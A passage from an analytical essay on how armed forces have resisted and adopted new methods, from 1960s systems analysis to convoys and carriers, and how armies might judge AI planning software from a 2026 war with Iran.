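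Enthoven and Smith deny that their office ran any of this. According to *Books*, Time's review of their book, they wrote that the office's technical role kept it out of the main decisions on the war, and that the Joint Chiefs dismissed its informal studies. Some of those studies disputed the military's figures. One concluded that even if the inflated body counts were accurate, the enemy had enough men to fight on for years. Another argued that the bombing of North Vietnam was ineffective.

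Historians give considerable support to Enthoven and Smith's denial, though both men had an obvious interest in blaming someone else for a lost war. Poole records Enthoven's argument against more bombing and the heated reply that civilian limits on the bombing were the real problem, an exchange that would make little sense if Enthoven had been running the campaign. Poole also warns that people have let Vietnam colour their view of McNamara's management reforms. Bacevich, in *Field Marshal McNamara*, likewise distinguishes managing the Pentagon from managing a war, and thinks McNamara learned the difference through painful experience.

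McNamara still bears responsibility, because he and President Johnson kept close control over the bombing and often chose targets themselves. But they were guided largely by a theory about gradual pressure and a fear of bringing China into the war. A cost-effectiveness study would have compared what the bombing achieved with what it cost, and when Enthoven's analysts made that comparison, their findings were unwelcome.

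The body count also differed from the numbers in a weapons comparison because officers reported it to superiors who judged them by it, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Enthoven says that Westmoreland had no interest in hard scientific analysis of which operations worked. The generals thus kept systems analysis largely out of operations, even though they used plenty of numbers.

### The services learn the method

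Officers began to adopt the analysts' method while still opposing the analysts. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs' annual plan used McNamara's format and compared alternative forces for each programme. Their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, called the analysis the most thorough he had seen in such a plan. Some officers became very good at it. Kent recalls in *Thinking About America’s Defense* that, as an Air Force brigadier general, he analysed every kind of programme for limiting the damage from a nuclear attack. He did this work for a Pentagon research office that competed with Systems Analysis.

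Learning the method did not always change what officers wanted. Poole writes that the services often devised categories to fit whatever data supported their existing goals. One Air Force general said, "Our program is cost-effective no matter what the cost."

By Enthoven's account, Richard Nixon promised to root out the whiz kids' approach, and after 1969 the office lost much of its power. Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, gave the services spending limits and let them propose their own forces within them. The analysts went from writing programmes to reviewing them, which is close to the advisory settlement in Abbott's scheme. But the five-year programme and the habit of defending a weapon with numbers survived. The Army now has its own officers for the work. In the recruiting notice *Functional Area 49 Operations Research and Systems Analysis Announcement*, Moten (2018), an Army major,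 offered them a growing field and described them as the Army's experts in data science.

### Absorbing AI in the same way

The Army has started to do something similar with AI. In October 2025 it created a specialty for AI officers. A spokesman called them "in-house" experts, according to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025). Serving officers could apply to transfer, and those with strong technical backgrounds had an advantage. The AI officers will help set up and manage the Army's AI systems, so the service will depend less on outside experts.

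If the 1960s are a guide, officers may readily accept planning software once people in uniform control it, and still keep their own judgment, though perhaps in an unhelpful way. A general who already favours a plan could have the staff change the assumptions until the software recommends it, much as the services made their programmes look cost-effective. The machine would then appear to have shaped a decision that the general had made beforehand, which is the reverse of nominal control.

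The comparison is weaker when it comes to checking the software's reasoning. An officer who disliked an analyst's answer could find the assumption about how many missiles would survive, change it and redo the calculation. A language model can list reasons for a campaign plan, but nobody can be sure that those reasons produced it. An AI officer might be able to run the system well but not check its judgment. Budget disputes also lasted for months, which gave the services time to train people and prepare a reply, while a headquarters at war may have only a night.

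Systems analysis also mostly did not extend to the work that generals valued most. The analysts could cancel a bomber, but the general in the field still planned his campaign. Software that drafts campaign plans takes on the work the analysts left to the generals. The 1960s are not evidence that generals can easily defend this role, because nobody seriously tried to take it from them. Enthoven and Smith complained that no one had insisted on systematic analysis of the Vietnam War.

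In the 1960s, the pressure on the services came mainly from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and his control of the budget. No enemy had won a war with systems analysis, so officers who disliked it could comply where they had to and wait for him to leave. Waiting would be less workable if a rival army seemed to be winning wars with its software, because the rival would have little reason to give it up.

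## When defeat overturned military resistance

Several armed forces resisted a new idea, suffered a disaster and then adopted it. People who expect officers to accept planning software once a rival wins with it can cite these cases as precedents. The table lists four of the best known.

| Case | What officers resisted | Evidence beforehand | Shock | Time to change | What officers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
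| Prussian army, 1806 | French methods, such as loose-order fighting by ordinary infantry and a citizen army | French victories over other states, but Prussian victories over the French | Napoleon destroys the army at Jena and Auerstedt | Under two years for new rules on who could be an officer, about seven for conscription | Command, and a larger part in planning |
| British Admiralty, 1917 | Sailing merchant ships in escorted groups | Convoys in earlier wars, and few losses among coal ships sailing in groups | Record shipping losses in April | Under three months from the start of Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign | Control of the convoys |
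| Battleship officers, 1940–42 | Making aircraft carriers the fleet's main weapon | Peacetime exercises in which carriers made surprise raids | Taranto and Pearl Harbor | Months in the Pacific | Command of the fleet, shared with more airmen |
| Israeli armour, 1973 | Relying on infantry and artillery to support tanks | Some experience of Egypt's anti-tank missiles, but a great tank victory in 1967 | Heavy tank losses in Sinai | Days for tactics, years for organisation | Command, and the tank as the main weapon |

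### Prussia's reformers before Jena

Napoleon broke the Prussian army on 14 October 1806 and entered Berlin thirteen days later (*Introducing #Scharnhorst*, The Strategy Bridge). In *Prussian Reformist Sentiment Before 1806*, Soefje (2025) finds that Prussian officers had already proposed or discussed every reform the army carried out between 1807 and 1813. Soefje therefore disputes the account, given by many historians, of a rigid army that defeat forced to rethink its methods.

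Leopold von Boyen, a future war minister, won an essay prize in 1804 for arguing that the third rank of infantry, which stood too far back to fire its muskets effectively, should learn to skirmish, or fight in loose order. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, who joined the army from Hanover in 1801, wanted to copy the French division, a force of infantry, cavalry and artillery that could march and fight alone. King Frederick William III saw no need for it until 1806, when the army was already on campaign, and reorganising on the march caused much confusion.

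Officers who opposed such changes had respectable evidence, because the Prussians had won almost every major battle against the French in the 1790s with their traditional tactics. The defeat at Jena therefore gave them new information as well as hurting their pride.

The defeat also changed who was in charge. The king appointed a reform commission under Scharnhorst to examine officers' conduct in the war, according to EBSCO. Weber notes in *The Reorganization of the Prussian Army After 1807* that the king put conservatives on it as well as reformers. Before the war, Scharnhorst's circle had debated its ideas in a club called the Military Society. Nobody revived the club after 1806, mainly because its leading members were too busy putting those ideas into practice. The campaign also removed many opponents of reform, according to Soefje. In Granovetter's threshold model, a few such removals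 can start a cascade.

Resistance lasted longest where reform threatened officers' social position. An order of 6 August 1808 ended the nobility's hold on the officer corps and required education for a peacetime commission, but it let each regiment's officers choose their own cadets. History of War's *General Gerhard Johann David von Scharnhorst, 1755-1813* reports that after the war they used this power to keep out people they disapproved of. The share of officers from the nobility and gentry, which had fallen to half during the fighting, had returned to two-thirds by 1850. The king and many officers also feared a citizen army, because commoners who fought for their country might expect rights in return. Soefje thinks that even the defeat at Jena did not overcome this fear, and that Prussia gave way only after the peace settlement had drastically cut its army.

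The reform that most strengthened officers' claim to judgment predated the defeat. Christian von Massenbach, a Prussian staff officer, proposed a general staff of trained planners in 1795, and the king approved it in November 1803. Other powers later copied it. After 1806 Scharnhorst developed it into what *Setting the Record Straight* (2019) calls a "collective or corporate genius", a body of officers trained to think well together because an army could not count on having a Napoleon.

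### The Admiralty's wrong number

In January 1917 a British Admiralty pamphlet advised against sending merchant ships in convoy wherever submarines might attack, because a submarine could fire into the middle of a group "with every chance of success". *Naval Operations*, the official history (Newbolt, 1931), describes the other objections. Admiral John Jellicoe, the head of the navy, had too few destroyers to act as escorts. Merchant captains told him that they could not keep formation and would much rather sail alone. The United States was still neutral and might not let convoys gather in its ports.

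Historians have often blamed naval officers for preferring to hunt submarines rather than escort freighters. That preference may have played a part, but most of these objections were practical, and the merchant captains had no naval tradition to protect. In February, however, Maurice Hankey, the secretary to the War Cabinet, noticed that despite its objections to merchant convoys, the navy always used convoy for its own main fleet and for troop transports.

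One of the main objections, that there were too many merchant ships to escort, also rested on a mistake. The Admiralty published a weekly count of about 2,500 arrivals at British ports and as many departures. To discourage the Germans, it had included every call by small coastal vessels. Commander Reginald Henderson went through the records with the Ministry of Shipping and found only 120 to 140 ocean-going arrivals and departures a week. A full convoy system would need about 70 destroyers. The navy could release fewer than half of those immediately, but it could start with some routes and add others as more destroyers became available.

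Meanwhile, the navy had been running a small trial that was not quite intentional. In February, at French request, it had begun sending coal ships across the Channel in rough groups, some with armed trawlers. In March and April these groups made 2,583 crossings and lost five ships.

April 1917 was the worst month of the submarine war. The Wreck of the Week's *Diary of the War* cites Lloyd's figures of 458 British, Allied and neutral ships sunk, totalling 882,227 tons. On 26 April Jellicoe cabled Washington that there was no immediate remedy except many more patrol craft, which he did not have. The same day Admiral Alexander Duff, who ran the anti-submarine division, sent him a minute recommending a general convoy system, and Jellicoe approved it the next day. Duff now reckoned that the navy could lose three ships from every convoy and be no worse off. Hansard's *ocean convoys* records a minister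 telling Parliament that homeward ocean convoys had lost only 1.44 percent of their tonnage by 19 January 1918.

The prime minister, David Lloyd George, had been pressing for convoys since the previous autumn. On 25 April the War Cabinet decided to send him to the Admiralty to investigate, but the admirals had changed their minds by the time he arrived on the 30th. The prospect of his visit may have hurried them. Still, Henderson's figures, the coal trade and America's entry into the war on 6 April had each removed a reason for refusing. The Admiralty could have inferred from the losses alone that its methods were failing, but not that convoys would work.

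### Carriers and tanks

In November 1940, 21 British biplanes from a single carrier put three Italian battleships out of action in harbour at Taranto. In December 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers crippled the American battle fleet at Pearl Harbor. Three days later, land-based Japanese aircraft sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and battlecruiser *Repulse* at sea.

American battleship officers had seen signs of this much earlier. In a 1929 exercise the carrier *Saratoga* left the main fleet and made a successful mock raid on the Panama Canal. Many of them still expected carriers to scout for the battleships, which was reasonable while aircraft were frail and carried small bombs. Even in June 1940, two German battleships caught the British carrier *Glorious* and sank her with gunfire. (They were the *Scharnhorst* and the *Gneisenau*, named after two of the Prussian reformers.)

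The US Navy had committed to buying carriers before Pearl Harbor. In July 1940, four months before Taranto, Congress authorised 18 of them along with seven battleships. The attack mostly changed how the navy used carriers, partly out of necessity, because they had been away from Pearl Harbor and many of the battleships were sunk or under repair. Military Strategy Magazine attributes the carrier's place at the centre of American sea power to combat and learning during the war. Surface officers still held much of the command. For example, Raymond Spruance, who was not a pilot, led two of the three American carriers at Midway in 1942.

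Israel's victory over Egypt in 1967 led its tank officers to rely on fast tank attacks with little help from infantry or artillery. In October 1973 Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal with large numbers of Soviet guided missiles and anti-tank rockets, and on 8 October they helped defeat an Israeli tank counter-attack. Israeli crews had met the missiles before, but only in small numbers. Within days they learned to watch for a launch, fire at the operator and keep moving.

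After the war Israel gave its tanks more infantry, mortar and artillery support. It also bought more tanks and brought its own design, the Merkava, into service in 1979. The chief of staff resigned after an official inquiry. Like the Prussians, the Israelis had resisted change partly because their old methods had recently won, which was a sensible reason as long as the enemy did not change.

### Horses after the machine gun

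Heavy losses do not reliably end an army's attachment to older ways of fighting. The cavalry survived the First World War, although machine guns and barbed wire had kept it largely idle on the Western Front for most of four years. In 1925 Field Marshal Douglas Haig, who had commanded the British armies in France, still described aircraft and tanks as accessories to the man and the horse.

Haig's side of the cavalry debate also had evidence. In Palestine in September 1918, British, Indian and Australian horsemen rode through a gap in the Ottoman lines and cut off much of the retreating army. Large cavalry forces also fought in Russia and Poland over the next two years. A big war usually provides examples for both sides of an argument, and officers tend to remember the ones that support the arm they favor.

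Most British cavalry regiments gave up their horses between 1928 and 1941. They kept their names, customs and many of their officers, who now commanded armoured cars and tanks. The American cavalry's last chief, General John Herr, defended the horse until March 1942, when the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, abolished his post. The British regiments' experience suggests that cavalry officers can accept a new machine more easily if they remain cavalrymen.

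### Better gunnery after a victory

The US Navy adopted a much better way of shooting without suffering any defeat. Morison (1950), a historian who had also written a biography of the officer responsible, explains that the sailor aiming a gun, called the pointer, used to set it for the estimated range and wait for the ship's roll to bring the sights onto the target. He had to fire slightly early to allow for his reaction time. In 1898 a British captain, Percy Scott, noticed that one of his pointers was shooting well in rough seas because he turned the elevating wheel back and forth to counter the roll. Scott changed the gears so that every pointer could do this, mounted the telescopic sight where the recoil would not drive it into the pointer's eye, and drilled his crews every day.

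An American lieutenant, William Sims, learned this "continuous-aim firing" from Scott in China in 1900 and sent Washington 13 reports on it. At first nobody answered. When Sims circulated copies among other officers, the navy's ordnance bureau replied that the method was impossible because five men could not move a gun fast enough to match the roll. The bureau had tested this on land, but at sea the gun tends to stay still while the ship moves around it, which makes the work easier. Officials eventually called Sims an egotist and a falsifier. He wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home late in 1902 and made him inspector of target practice.

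The evidence for the new gunnery method was unusually clear. In 1899, five American ships each fired at an old lightship for five minutes from 1,600 yards, and together they hit its sails twice. Six years later, one gunner at the same range hit a target 75 feet by 25 feet 15 times in a minute. But the navy had just beaten Spain with the old method, even though only 121 of its 9,500 shots had hit.

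Morison thinks that the deepest reason for resistance was that a navy is a society built around its weapons, so a new weapon threatens a way of life. He takes seriously the old joke that officers defended battleships against carriers because battleships made more comfortable homes. He also blames Sims a little. Sims said that he wanted "scalps", and by making the quarrel so bitter he left self-respecting opponents no easy way to agree with him. (By 1917 Sims was an admiral in London, and Lloyd George quoted his views to the War Cabinet when arguing for convoys.)

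### Posen against Rosen

Two American political scientists disagree about what usually produces such changes. Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), studied France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He argued that armed forces seldom change how they fight of their own accord, and that defeat, or the fear of it, leads civilians to intervene, often with advice from a dissident officer. Stephen Rosen replied in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that writers overstate the role of civilians and that defeat is neither necessary nor sufficient for change. He argued that peacetime change depends on respected senior officers who conclude that war is changing and create a path to promotion for younger officers who practise the new methods. Small Wars Journal calls Rosen's theory "bottom-up", which is a little misleading because the theory focuses on generals and admirals.

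Aircraft carriers are Rosen's best example here. Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship captain, ran naval aviation from 1921, and a 1926 law reserved command of carriers for officers qualified in flying, so an ambitious pilot could now hope to command a ship. Ernest King, already a captain, learned to fly at 48, commanded a carrier and went on to lead the navy in the Second World War. But Congress passed the law, so even this change needed some civilian help.

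Sims's appeal to Roosevelt supports half of Posen's argument, because a civilian forced the change, but after a victory rather than a defeat. Morison goes further than Posen and endorses the naval writer Alfred Thayer Mahan's claim that no military service can reform itself. That seems too strong, since Scott and Sims were serving officers who had the method working on their own ships before Roosevelt heard of it. Rosen could add that the reform lasted because gunnery officers started to do better in promotions.

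The convoy decision partly supports both Posen and Rosen, because a prime minister pressed for it and a naval commander found the figures that made it practical. The Prussian case also partly supports both. Defeat gave the reformers power, as Posen would expect, but they had worked out their ideas in peacetime and already had a general staff. Israel's tank crews changed their tactics during the fighting, before any minister could have told them to. Rosen's account of peacetime does not cover that change, and the civilians Posen emphasizes had little to do with it.

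Applied to planning software, Posen's theory suggests watching what ministers do after a rival's victory, and Rosen's suggests watching who becomes a general. But the path to promotion that Rosen describes worked for aircraft carriers because they needed officers to command them. An officer who championed machine-made campaign plans would be arguing for giving generals less to do. Armies can offer such officers careers running the software, as the US Army has begun to do, but that is a different job from planning campaigns.

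### The resistance that nobody remembers

Cases like these make military resistance look more foolish than it was. Suppose officers resist 40 new ideas over a century and are right to resist 30 of them. Those 30 ideas mostly vanish, and historians write about the other ten. Readers then conclude that resisting officers are nearly always wrong, although they were right three times out of four.

Heinrich von Bülow is now forgotten, but before Jena his books were widely read in the Prussian army. He held that all infantry should fight in loose order and that the traditional lines were fit only for parades. Most officers thought this too radical, and a month before the battle the king, whom he had also insulted in print, imprisoned him. Despite the defeat, the officers who rejected Bülow's scheme were right for their own time. The French themselves combined skirmishers with dense columns, and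 after 1806 the Prussian reformers trained skirmishers but kept close formations too. European infantry fought largely in close order for another half century, until faster-firing rifles made casualties too high.

In a passage quoted by Military Strategy Magazine, the strategist Colin Gray wrote that enthusiasts for military novelties had repeatedly promised to overturn strategy in the past century, and that only nuclear weapons had possibly done so. His standard is high, because carriers transformed naval war even if they left strategy much as it was. But his observation is a fair warning against treating officers' doubts about AI as another case of the Admiralty failing to recognize the importance of a new weapon.

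The choice of shocks has the same flaw. All four cases in the table are disasters that led to reform, so they cannot show how often disasters have that effect. Estimating that would require starting with a list of defeats and counting how many led the losers to change their methods and how many led them only to blame individuals or circumstances.

### What officers gained by giving way

These shocks replaced weapons, tactics and ways of organising, but officers stayed in charge. Several of the changes gave them more to decide. After Jena, trained staff officers had a stronger claim to plan campaigns than any Prussian officers before them. Convoys put merchant captains under naval orders, which Newbolt described as more state control than a visionary socialist would dare to propose. Carrier admirals had to fight enemies they could not see, and Israeli tank commanders had to coordinate their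 attacks with infantry and guns.

Officers could therefore accept these reforms and still take pride in their judgment, which must have made it easier to give way. They could not take the same pride if software planned their campaigns. How quickly navies adopted convoys and carriers is thus a poor guide to how quickly generals would hand planning to software after a defeat. These cases also do not show that generals would refuse, because generals have not yet faced that choice after a defeat.

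Continuous-aim firing is the case that comes closest to taking judgment away from someone. Morison writes that the new method turned the gun pointer from a kind of individual artist into a trained technician. But pointers were enlisted sailors with no say in the change, and the gunnery officers above them became more important. Generals offered a machine's campaign plan would also stand to lose judgment, but unlike the pointers, they could refuse.

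## How armies misread other countries' wars

A rival's first success with planning software will probably come in a war against somebody else. Officers elsewhere will have to rely on attachés' reports, press articles and the winner's own claims to judge how much the software contributed. Armies have often misjudged the effect of new weapons in other countries' wars, even when the weapons were easy to see.

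### Machine guns in Manchuria

Japan and Russia fought in Manchuria in 1904 and 1905 with machine guns, barbed wire and heavy artillery, and the major powers sent officers to watch. In *Aspects of the Russo-Japanese War* (Lone and Towle, 1998), the historian Philip Towle writes that the British forces worked harder to learn from this war than from any other foreign campaign. They sent generals to both sides and produced three official histories.

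Observers of the Russo-Japanese War saw most of what mattered. The Japanese took the fortress of Port Arthur only after months of assaults, nearly 60,000 casualties and a bombardment by heavy guns. Cavalry on both sides mostly dismounted and fought with carbines. British officers with each army reported that infantry now spread out to survive.

General Sir Ian Hamilton, one of the most senior British observers of the Russo-Japanese War, wrote that war is essentially the triumph "of one will over a weaker will" and that the best defence was an army inspired by the idea of attack (quoted in The Diplomat, 2014). He had some grounds for this, because Japan had kept attacking and won. But Japan also suffered terrible losses, which according to HistoryNet were higher than necessary in nearly every victory.

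Japan's commanders knew how close they had come to failing. Stewart Lone, Towle's co-author, writes that Yamagata Aritomo, the army's chief of staff, decided after the battle of Mukden in March 1905 that the army could not continue the war. He asked the prime minister to give the public only financial reasons for seeking peace, but the prime minister refused. Foreign observers meanwhile overrated Japan's strength. An army that copies a winner may therefore adopt methods that brought the winner close to failure.

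The observers explained away evidence that did not suit them. Most blamed the cavalry's poor showing on bad horsemen or bad ground. Conservatives in Britain attributed Japan's success to courage and wide flanking marches. Their view gradually prevailed, and British infantry tactics became more old-fashioned. General Sir Montagu Gerard, who died during the campaign, had seen more clearly than most where warfare was heading, but the army never printed his reports. Towle concludes that officers largely "see what they expect to see". He also guesses that the branches most affected would have angrily rejected more accurate reports, had anyone written them. That reaction would have reflected their professional identity.

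Reading selectively can also lead to the right answer. Captain William Pakenham, who watched the naval battles from the Japanese flagship, reported that future battles would be fought at long range and that gunners shot better when they aimed each gun separately. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who was planning a new battleship with centrally controlled guns, accepted the first point and ignored the second. The First World War showed that he was right to do both.

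Kenda (2005), in *Lessons Learned From the Use of the Machine Gun*, a thesis for the US Army's staff college, finds that none of five major armies had fully worked the weapon into its formations by 1914. Kenda blames a mixture of tactical culture, bureaucracy and supply problems. The historian John Ellis had put most of the blame on culture, because officers wanted to believe that man, not machine, was master of the battlefield. But David Armstrong, who studied the US Army's records, found more practical objections. The guns used huge amounts of ammunition for few hits, they broke down, and crews had trouble judging the range. Armstrong drew on American observers' reports, while Ellis did not examine first-hand sources on this war. At least in the American case, then, pride may have mattered less than reasonable doubts about the weapon.

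### What China took from the Gulf War

China's army learned from another country's war much faster. In 1991 the American-led coalition defeated the Iraqi army in Kuwait with a 100-hour ground attack, and lost only a few hundred troops in the whole war. Many of Iraq's tanks were Soviet or Chinese designs, like China's own. In January 1993 Jiang Zemin, the Communist Party's leader, told China's forces to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions.

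The political scientist Taylor Fravel argues in *Active Defense* (2019) that China changes its strategy in this way when the conduct of war has shifted and the party is united. He attributes the two-year delay to splits in the leadership after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and little of it to doubts about the war.

Chinese officers also had less to lose than a cavalryman in 1905. The lesson called for newer weapons, more money and better-educated commanders, and it left planning with them. (The forces did shed half a million people in the late 1990s, so not everybody gained.)

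An army can also learn quickly and still draw the wrong lesson. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that technology produced such a lopsided result only because the Iraqis made serious mistakes. For example, they heaped sand around their tanks, which revealed their positions and did not stop shells. One of his main cases was the battle in which Captain McMaster's troop fought. If he is right, an army that bought American-style weapons to fight a skilful enemy would have been disappointed.

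### Drones over Nagorno-Karabakh

In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan took back much of the territory it had lost to Armenian forces in the 1990s. Its Turkish and Israeli drones destroyed tanks, guns and air-defence vehicles, and its defence ministry published videos of the strikes. Many commentators declared a revolution in warfare.

The political scientist Antonio Calcara and his colleagues argued in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) that air war remains a contest between hiding and finding, and that modern air defences and electronic jamming can defeat drones like those Azerbaijan used against Armenia in 2020. Armenia's defences were mostly old and poorly connected. Azerbaijan also spent several times as much on its forces as Armenia did, and its infantry had to climb to the town of Shusha and fight for it at close quarters.

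The drones still mattered. Azerbaijan would probably have lost far more men without them, and Calcara and his colleagues were judging the drones of that time. But the dispute shows how the form of the evidence can mislead. Drones filmed their own successes, while nobody had similar footage of the infantry in Shusha or of the drones that missed, so someone who learned about the war from the videos would naturally have given the drones too much credit.

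### The war with Iran as evidence about AI

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, predicts that people will remember the attack as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI. Palantir builds Maven, so he has an interest in the claim.

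Officers described a more modest role for AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said that AI sifted data in seconds and that people would always decide what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop. His spokesman said AI did the initial screening and analysts did the checking, Jewish World Review reports. Senior officials quoted in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, made the strongest claim, telling Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) that the time needed to coordinate targeting had fallen from weeks to hours and that the question now was "not whether it works".

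The most concrete benefit was faster threat warnings for aircrews, not help with choosing targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who runs Air Force special operations, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the tool cut the time for a threat warning to reach the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

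None of these officials claimed that AI had planned the campaign or set its aims. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* does say that Maven includes tools for drafting and testing courses of action, but adds that the extent of human oversight in Iran remains unclear. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also found it unclear exactly how the military was using Maven. The war therefore provides little evidence about the use of AI for strategic judgment.

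Many of the published accounts also go back to the same few people, and an article that repeats an official or vendor already quoted elsewhere adds little evidence. CSIS relied partly on unpublished Palantir documents, product demonstrations and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Kahn and colleagues also cite Manson.

Some figures have changed in retelling. Pakistan Observer's *AI-enabled war on Iran* applies the comparison of twenty people with two thousand to the Iran campaign, although it comes from the earlier Scarlet Dragon exercises. The same article puts the number of targets struck by American forces at over 15,000 by the thirteenth day, whereas Cooper's count on the twelfth day was 5,500. The Jakarta Post's opinion article *AI war has arrived, but the revolution isn’t done* (2026) describes AI systems running every step from finding a target to assessing the damage without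 human processing in between, which contradicts what Cooper said.

Even careful sources disagree about how unusual the pace was. CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before Maven. Cooper called the opening nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq, when the United States had no Maven. The two comparisons may use different measures, but they imply very different answers about what AI added.

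### What the attackers had besides AI

Control of the air and good intelligence explain much of the bombing. Ifri's *Fury from the Skies*, a French study from May 2026, notes that two earlier rounds of attacks had worn down Iran's air defences. It lists AI-assisted targeting as one of several improvements the Israeli air force made over twenty years, along with longer-range missiles and four times as many sorties.

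In June 2025 Israeli aircraft operated freely over Iran throughout a twelve-day campaign, according to CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century*. Australia's Air and Space Power Centre (2026) describes Iran's missile batteries as often semi-fixed and badly networked, with crews unskilled at avoiding attack. Israel lost 109 aircraft to missiles and guns in 1973 and afterwards tied its intelligence work closely to destroying air defences. Andrew Curtis, a retired British air commodore, told Middle East Eye that Israel had spent decades collecting intelligence on Iran's defences.

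An attacker with such advantages could have hit many targets without AI, as the Americans did in Iraq in 1991 and 2003. But analysts cannot simply separate AI's contribution from that of intelligence, because AI helped produce some of the intelligence. HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict* credits the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to both months of surveillance and AI-assisted work on targets, and adds that the precise function of the AI tools is classified.

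It is also unclear whether the war succeeded. Cooper says that the United States achieved its military objectives in under 40 days. Ifri assesses five declared objectives and finds that the attackers largely destroyed Iran's navy, partly achieved their aims against its nuclear and missile programmes, and failed to topple the regime or disrupt its allied militias. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Cooper had reportedly told Washington in July that the target list was mostly used up. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

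### How far one victory should change a general's mind

Suppose a general thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI planning gives an army a large advantage in winning wars. A rival that plans with AI then wins a war. How much should the general's belief change?

How much a rival's victory should raise a general's belief that AI planning is decisive depends on how likely the rival was to win anyway. Suppose the general initially puts the chance that AI planning is decisive at 20 percent. The rival was much the stronger side, so it had an 80 percent chance of winning if AI planning is decisive and a 60 percent chance if it is not. Out of 100 situations like this, AI planning is decisive in 20, and the rival wins 16 of those. It is not decisive in the other 80, and the rival wins 48 of those. AI planning is therefore decisive in 16 of the rival's 64 wins, or 25 percent, so the victory raises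 the general's belief by only five points.

If the rival was weak and had only a 10 percent chance of winning without decisive AI, the same victory is much stronger evidence:

| Rival's chance of winning if AI planning is not decisive | Belief before the war | Belief after the rival wins | Belief after the rival fails to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% | 67% | 5% |

In the invented example of the adoption rule, leaders deferred to AI once they thought the chance that a rival had an edge was above 30 percent. A victory by a strong rival would leave their estimate just below that threshold, while a victory by a weak rival would raise it far above. A second victory by the strong rival would raise the estimate to about 31 percent, so a run of easy wins could also persuade them. These wins should not persuade them if they all have the same cause, such as an excellent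 air force.

The general learns more when the favourite fails to win than when it wins, because a failure lowers the general's belief from 20 percent to 11. Someone who regards the Iran war as a failure might reason this way, while someone who regards it as a success should still change their belief only a little, since few people expected Iran to hold off the American and Israeli air forces. Both would be stretching the evidence, because the reports from Iran are more about targeting than planning.

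How much a victory should change an observer's view of AI depends on the chance of winning without decisive AI, which nobody can observe. Many Chinese officers had expected Iraq to inflict heavy losses on the Americans, so they had good reason to change their minds a great deal in 1991. A general who dislikes planning software can raise the estimate after the war by saying that the rival was bound to win, and an alarmed minister can lower it by calling the loser formidable. Both could do the arithmetic correctly, and the general could still put the probability that AI was decisive at 25 percent while the minister put it at 67 percent.

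### Why planning software is harder to see than a weapon

An attaché in Manchuria could watch a machine gun fire, count the dead and recommend that his government buy the weapon. Armies could also capture one and take it apart. Planning software is harder to observe because it runs on secret networks inside a headquarters and produces plans that look much like those a staff wrote. A rival that stole a copy would still lack its data and the habits of the officers who used it.

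Outsiders also see only the plan that the winner carried out. They do not know what the staff would have done without the software, or whether the commander accepted the machine's proposal, rewrote it or had already decided before seeing it. The commander may not be sure either. For an army deciding whether to defer to AI, this is the most important gap in what outsiders know, because a rival could win with software that its generals overruled every week. Observers who copied the supposed deference would give up the judgment that had won the war.

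The people who know how much software contributed to a war have reasons to mislead others about it. A company that sells the software wants customers. A government may exaggerate its software's abilities to frighten enemies, or hide them to keep an advantage. A victorious general may prefer to take the credit himself.

### Ambiguity as shelter and as alarm

Officers who want to keep strategic judgment can easily explain away an unclear case, much as the observers in Manchuria explained away the cavalry's failure. After Iran they can point out that the air defences were already broken, and they can cite the American strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day, which killed more than 150 civilians. O'Connor mentions reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. RUSI attributes the strike to faulty historical data and calls this a human error,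 which weakens the case against the machine.

The same uncertainty can lead to exaggerated fear. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged that belief. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. A similar fear about AI might last much longer, because satellite photographs can't show how many campaign plans a rival's software has written. The Pakistan Observer article already asserts that every general staff is asking how quickly it can "stand up our own Maven".

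Professional observers have drawn more varied conclusions. Ifri wants European air forces to build up their means of attacking air defences, their stocks of munitions and their arms industry. The Cipher Brief expects the major powers to strengthen their air defences. *Joint Air Campaigns* (2026), a study from USI of India, looks at air superiority, intelligence and AI together. If most general staffs read the war in these ways, they will place large orders for missiles and change little about who plans campaigns.

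### Observations that would settle more

Some kinds of evidence would separate the effect of planning software from everything else. Roughly in order of value, they are:

1. **A war between well-matched armies, only one of which plans with AI.** A victory for that army would be much more informative than another defeat of a weaker country, especially if it happened more than once.
2. **Records of a disagreement.** If the software proposed a plan that the staff had rejected or never considered, and the commander adopted it and won, outsiders would know that the machine had changed something. They would need the opposite cases too, in which commanders overruled it.
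3. **Forecasts written before the fighting.** An intelligence service that put a number on each side's chances beforehand could not adjust it later to suit its opinion of AI.
4. **Changes in the rival's own headquarters.** An army that really trusted its software would probably cut its planning staffs or promote different people. Both are easier to detect than the software, although a government might also cut staffs to save money.
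5. **An interruption.** If a headquarters lost its software to jamming or a legal dispute and its plans got no worse, the software had probably added little.

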